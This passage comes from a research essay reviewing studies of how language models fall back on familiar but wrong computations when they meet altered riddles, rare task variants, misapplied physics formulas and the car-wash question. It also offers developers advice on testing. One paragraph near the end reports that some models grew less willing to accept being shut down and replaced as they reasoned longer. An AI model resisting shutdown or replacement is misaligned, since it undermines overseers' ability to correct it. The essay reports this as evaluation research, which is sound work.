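Gema and colleagues compared shorter and longer reasoning on counting questions that contained irrelevant mathematical puzzles. They either asked for a given amount of reasoning in the prompt, or had each model answer every question five times and ranked the five responses by length. With the second method, when a question contained five puzzles, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 per cent in its shorter responses to 30 per cent in its longer ones. The questions were the same, so their difficulty doesn't explain the drop. But a response could be long because it had already gone wrong, and R1 did not show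 this decline when the prompt set the length.

Irrelevant text lowered accuracy only slightly unless it resembled a problem to solve. Remarks about philosophy, cognitive biases or language models lowered accuracy by at most about two percentage points, even though some mentioned a wrong total.

Gema and colleagues also disguised trivial questions as famous paradoxes. One example stated the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there are. The answer is one, and D is to solve the birthday problem. Responses typically named the paradox and then attempted its usual solution. Adding irrelevant puzzles to these questions tended to raise accuracy, most clearly in OpenAI's o3. The researchers think the extra text made the paradox harder to recognise. A D that is switched off until something triggers it should behave this way, but an overridden D with a weaker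 cue would produce the same improvement.

For these tasks, the researchers report accuracy rather than how the wrong answers were distributed. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) offers a measure that comes closer. It splits a model's error into bias, which is systematic, and variance, which is inconsistency between attempts:

error = bias² + variance.

As models reasoned longer on multiple-choice, coding and safety tasks, variance made up a larger share of their error. Long reasoning may therefore make mistakes more scattered instead of strengthening one consistent distractor.

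However, a high share of variance in the error does not rule out D. Suppose a model gives D's answer, scored as 1, on 20 per cent of attempts and T's answer, scored as 0, on the rest. Its bias is 0.2, so bias² is 0.04, and its variance is 0.16. Variance makes up 80 per cent of the error, although every wrong answer is D's. A test for D therefore has to record which wrong answers the model gives.

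### Rare tasks that seem solved

A performance gap can close on easy questions and reopen on harder ones. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) found that language models did worse when the right answer was unlikely text. The models sometimes changed sentences that were correct as written but improbable, much as models do on the Resisting Correction task.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, the same group (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) then tested an early version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Its accuracy at decoding a simple cipher ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely messages to 92 per cent for the most likely. On five tasks that each had a common and a rare version, such as sorting words into alphabetical or reverse alphabetical order, o1 scored about the same on both versions. Earlier models had done much worse on at least some of the rare versions.

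On harder questions, o1 again did better at common tasks than at rarer variants of them. When all the words to be sorted began with "i", it did better at alphabetical order than at reverse order. It also decoded a cipher that shifts letters by 13 places, the usual number, better than one that shifts them by 12, but only when the messages were less likely. It formed acronyms from second letters nearly as well as from first letters (99.9 against 100 per cent), but used far more reasoning tokens for the second letters.

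These results fit both an override that takes more work on rare tasks and a model that has had less practice at them. The cipher errors could help distinguish the two. Shifting "stay" forward by 12 places gives "efmk". A model that decoded this with the more common rule would move the letters back by 13 and produce "rszx", with every letter one place too early. Such errors would point to D, while random wrong letters would point to a weak T. McCoy and colleagues report accuracy and token counts, but don't break down the errors this way. o1 is also two years old, so the results are mainly useful for showing that an easy test can miss a remaining weakness.

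### Famous problems with one condition changed

An altered version of a famous problem gives D a strong cue, because it still resembles a question whose answer the model may have memorised. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) found that models solved well-known puzzles but tended to fail on trivial versions of them.

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested this on nine newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with extended reasoning off. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Each model answered 30 such pairs ten times. The models averaged 84.9 per cent on the real riddles and 50.7 per cent on the altered ones.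 All nine did worse on the altered versions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop.

In 90.8 per cent of the errors on altered riddles, the model looked for a trick. This is weaker evidence for D than it seems, because a literal reading of such an easy question seldom gives a wrong answer, and the trick need not be the one from the original riddle. A memory test, which gave each model the first 40 per cent of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word, is more informative. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original (odds ratio 1.43) and the less likely it was to solve the altered version (odds ratio 0.76).

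Other studies counted how often the old answer itself came back:

- *ReverseMath* (2026) rewrote mathematical problems so that they asked for a different quantity, and found that models sometimes gave the original problem's answer. This happened more often with older benchmarks, as one would expect if models had memorised them, although a model might also copy the number if the new problem states it.
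- *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) included a version of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about whether to switch doors in a game show, in which switching is the wrong choice. Several models still recommended switching.
- *CounterCount* (2026) asked 16 models that process images to count features in altered pictures. Accuracy fell from 91.6 per cent on normal pictures to 49.5 per cent. The usual count made up 39.1 per cent of all answers and other wrong counts 11.4 per cent, so 77 per cent of the errors matched D's answer.

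The design of the question affects how much we can learn from such figures. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), five models were always right about ordinary pictures but averaged 25 per cent on altered ones when asked, for instance, whether a five-legged puma had four legs. A yes-or-no question allows only one wrong answer, so every error matches D. *CounterCount* allowed other wrong answers and found few.

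Altered problems don't always revive the original answer. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) removed clues from public logic puzzles so that each had several valid solutions, including the original. The researchers used ordinary solving procedures to predict how often three open models would give the original solution. The models' rates were within 0.6 percentage points of the prediction, with a margin of error of about five or six points. However, it is unknown whether the models had seen the puzzles in training, and if they hadn't, they had no memorised answer to bring back.

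### Noticing the change and still getting it wrong

A model that has switched D off should fail mainly when it doesn't notice that the problem has changed. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured noticing and accuracy separately in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*. They altered 84 competition-style mathematics problems and wrote 80 puzzles that resemble famous ones but have trivial solutions. Another language model read the start of each response and judged whether the tested model had noticed the altered condition. The table shows some of the puzzle results.

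| Model | Noticed, reasoning off | Noticed, reasoning on | Correct, reasoning off | Correct, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84% | 96% | 68% | 37% |
| Qwen3-235B | 86% | 97% | 65% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89% | 80% | 73% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 94% | 66% | 66% |

With reasoning on, the two Qwen models noticed the condition more often but answered correctly much less often, so misreading the input doesn't fully explain their failures. In one puzzle about breeding rabbits, the rabbits are permanently infertile. A reasoning model reinterpreted this as temporary infertility and went back to the Fibonacci sequence, which solves the famous version.

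The researchers also compared each paragraph of reasoning with the solutions to the original and altered problems. In wrong responses, the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution grew as the reasoning went on, so D was visible in the written reasoning of many failures. The comparison is rough because it relies on text similarity, and the researchers did not count how many final answers matched those of the original problems.

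Forcing Qwen3-32B to answer after 2,000 tokens of reasoning raised its accuracy from 30 to 51 per cent on altered problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, but lowered it from 73 to 29 per cent on the original problems. The familiar solution probably needs more tokens than the altered one, so the limit weakened D more than T. A developer who limits reasoning to expose D could therefore see a good score and wrongly conclude that D is gone.

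Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models*, used calculations in which D gives a recognisable number. One example is the warming effect of additional carbon dioxide. If the concentration rises from C₀ to C, a simple formula for the effect, in watts per square metre, is

5.35 × (C − C₀)/C₀,

while the more accurate one is

5.35 × ln(C/C₀).

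For a 10 per cent increase, they give 0.54 and 0.51. For a doubling, they give 5.35 and 3.71, so the simple formula no longer works.

The researchers wrote matched problems of this kind for 72 physical mechanisms. Open models scored 13 to 57 percentage points lower when the familiar formula did not apply. Depending on the model and its settings, 32 to 69 per cent of their wrong answers were within 2 per cent of the value the familiar formula gives. Few answers would fall that close by chance, so these errors are much stronger evidence that the models used D than a wrong choice between two options would be. Using D does not explain the other errors.

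Recognising that the formula was invalid didn't stop the models from using it. DeepSeek V4 Flash called the formula invalid in 32 per cent of the problems where the formula did not apply and 6 per cent of those where it did. But about half of its wrong answers matched the formula's value, whether it had called the formula valid (52 per cent) or invalid (53 per cent).

The model may have had no alternative to the familiar formula. On 17 mechanisms, its accuracy rose from 23 to 54 per cent when the prompt included a handbook of 60 formulas, and to 97 per cent when the prompt gave only the right one. A warning that the familiar formula did not apply raised accuracy by at most 8.4 points in any model. In many of these failures, therefore, D probably ran with little or no competition from T. These failures show that D is still in the model, but not that an override has broken down.

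Extended reasoning helped the strongest models. On 46 textbook problems with a similar trap, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored 71 and 78 per cent without it, while every frontier model tested with it scored 97 to 99 per cent. The results for the 2025 models in the table above may therefore not hold for current models. But neither reasoning nor size consistently narrowed the gap among the open models that Ran and colleagues tested.

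### A distractor that still counts when the answer is right

All these tests look for D in wrong answers, but a question about a car wash lets us look for it in right ones. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), the question began as a social media post asking whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) reports similar answers from Gemini and DeepSeek. Here D is choosing by distance, and T is working out what the errand requires.

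*The Model Says Walk* (2026) measured the strength of each model's preference, using the score

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive),

which is positive when the model favours walking. The researchers varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is close.

If a model switched D off when the errand required a car, distance would stop mattering and the car-wash curve would be flat. If it overrode D, the curve would still slope but lie below the coffee-shop curve. All seven models showed the second pattern. Needing the car lowered each model's score by a roughly constant amount across distances, between 2.0 and 10.1 depending on the model.

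Six of the models still preferred walking at 100 metres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving with an average score of −2.4, or about 92 per cent of the probability the two answers shared. Removing or contradicting the distance moved all seven models towards driving. The distance therefore still made the right answer less likely in GPT-OSS-120B, even though the model preferred that answer, as one would expect under override but not under reuse.

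This is the clearest behavioural sign of an overridden distractor in these stress tests, but it is indirect because changing the distance in a prompt can affect several computations at once. The models also had to answer immediately, so a model that reasons first might behave differently.

An invented example shows why the slope matters for testing. Suppose a model's coffee-shop score is +4 at 100 metres and +6 at 10 metres, and the need for the car lowers both by 5. The model then scores −1 at 100 metres and passes, but +1 at 10 metres and fails. A test only at 100 metres would miss the failure.

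A longer prompt can also bring back the wrong answer. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended driving in all 20 trials when its prompt was only a short framework for structured reasoning. When the same framework was part of a longer prompt from a working product, the model recommended driving in none of 20 trials with one version and six of 20 with another. Seven of the 20 responses to the second version mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, but only two of those seven recommended driving, so noticing the requirement was again not enough. The study used a single question with two possible answers, so it can't show whether the longer prompt favoured D in particular or weakened the model's reasoning in general.

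### Fresh mistakes and ambiguous prompts

An error that matches D's answer does not have to come from the old, flawed computation. A model that has never seen the original problem might still give the original answer if it overlooks the altered condition and correctly solves the rest.

In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made 5,383 pairs of medical cases by changing the few details that distinguish one disease from a similar one. They counted how often a model that had diagnosed the first case correctly gave the same diagnosis for the second. Random errors would seldom produce the same diagnosis, because there were 49 diseases to choose from. But most of the details still fit the first disease, so even a model with no bias towards it might choose it. GPT-5 missed the changed details entirely in more than 35 per cent of its errors. When it mentioned them, it more often analysed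 them too little than explained them away.

An experimenter could separate recall from oversight by making the same kind of change to famous problems and to obscure ones of similar difficulty. The change should affect the famous problems more if the cause is recall, but should affect both if it is oversight. The link with memorisation that Fascendini and colleagues found and the stronger effect of older benchmarks in *ReverseMath* both favour recall as the explanation for at least some of the errors, though neither finding identifies the computation inside the model.

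The prompt may also contribute to the errors. "How is this possible?" implies that there is something to explain, so looking for a trick is a reasonable response to an altered riddle. Fascendini and colleagues therefore accepted any answer that resolved the question logically, and the models still did much worse on the altered versions. People did better than the models: a hundred adults, answering six questions each, were right on 80.5 per cent of the altered riddles by the same standard. Unclear questions may account for some of people's errors, but are unlikely to explain all of the models' shortfall.

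A model may also read a strange condition as a typo, which is often a sensible guess about what a user meant. Jang and colleagues tested this by telling Qwen3-32B that the problem contained no errors and that it should follow the instructions as written. They tried three versions of this hint, and accuracy on the altered AIME problems rose from 30 per cent to between 36 and 43 per cent, with margins of error of about six to eight points. The model still failed most of the problems, so assuming a typo explains at most part of the failure.

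### What a developer can infer from a passed test

A pass shows that the model gave T's answer on the inputs tested. If the model overrides D, T was strong enough on those inputs, but the pass doesn't show by how much. The margin could plausibly be narrow, since T was often active in the negation studies but too weak to determine the answer. If the model switches D off, the pass shows that it read those inputs correctly, and the main risk is that it will misread a different wording or topic. If it reuses D, both D and the correcting step worked, and either could fail on other inputs. A pass is most likely to carry over to new conditions if D is absent, though T could still fail for other reasons.

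Repeating a test doesn't reveal which of these cases applies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed the car-wash question in all 100 further trials with the short prompt. This puts the failure rate for that question and prompt below about 3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but it did not predict what happened with the longer prompt.

A more useful check is to vary the strength of D's cue and measure the model's preference, as *The Model Says Walk* did with distance. If the preference for T shrinks steadily as the cue gets stronger, D probably still affects the preference. If it stays level and then drops suddenly, the cue may have triggered a computation that was inactive. To confirm that the cue affects the model, the developer needs a control in which it should affect the answer, like the trip to the coffee shop.

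Test questions should also have several possible wrong answers, only one of which D would produce, and each question should have a matched version without the distractor. When a model fails, giving it what T requires, such as the right formula, helps show whether T was missing or D outweighed it. Developers with access to the weights can ablate D on questions the model gets right to test whether the model overrides D or reuses it.

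Safety tests need the same variation in conditions. Gema and colleagues asked models how they would feel about being switched off and replaced by a better assistant. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers accepting replacement fell from 60 to 47 per cent, while o3's rose from 72 to 76 per cent. The models were choosing between two stated attitudes, so the results are weak evidence about how a model would act and no evidence of a surviving distractor. But a developer who tested only one reasoning length would have missed the change, and Gema and colleagues recommend testing across the full range.

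Developers should rerun the distractor tests after any later training, even if they are fine-tuning the model for a new purpose on data unrelated to the original failure. If D is absent, it can return only if training builds it, but if it remains in the weights, very little training may bring it back, since old abilities returned quickly in several of the fine-tuning experiments.
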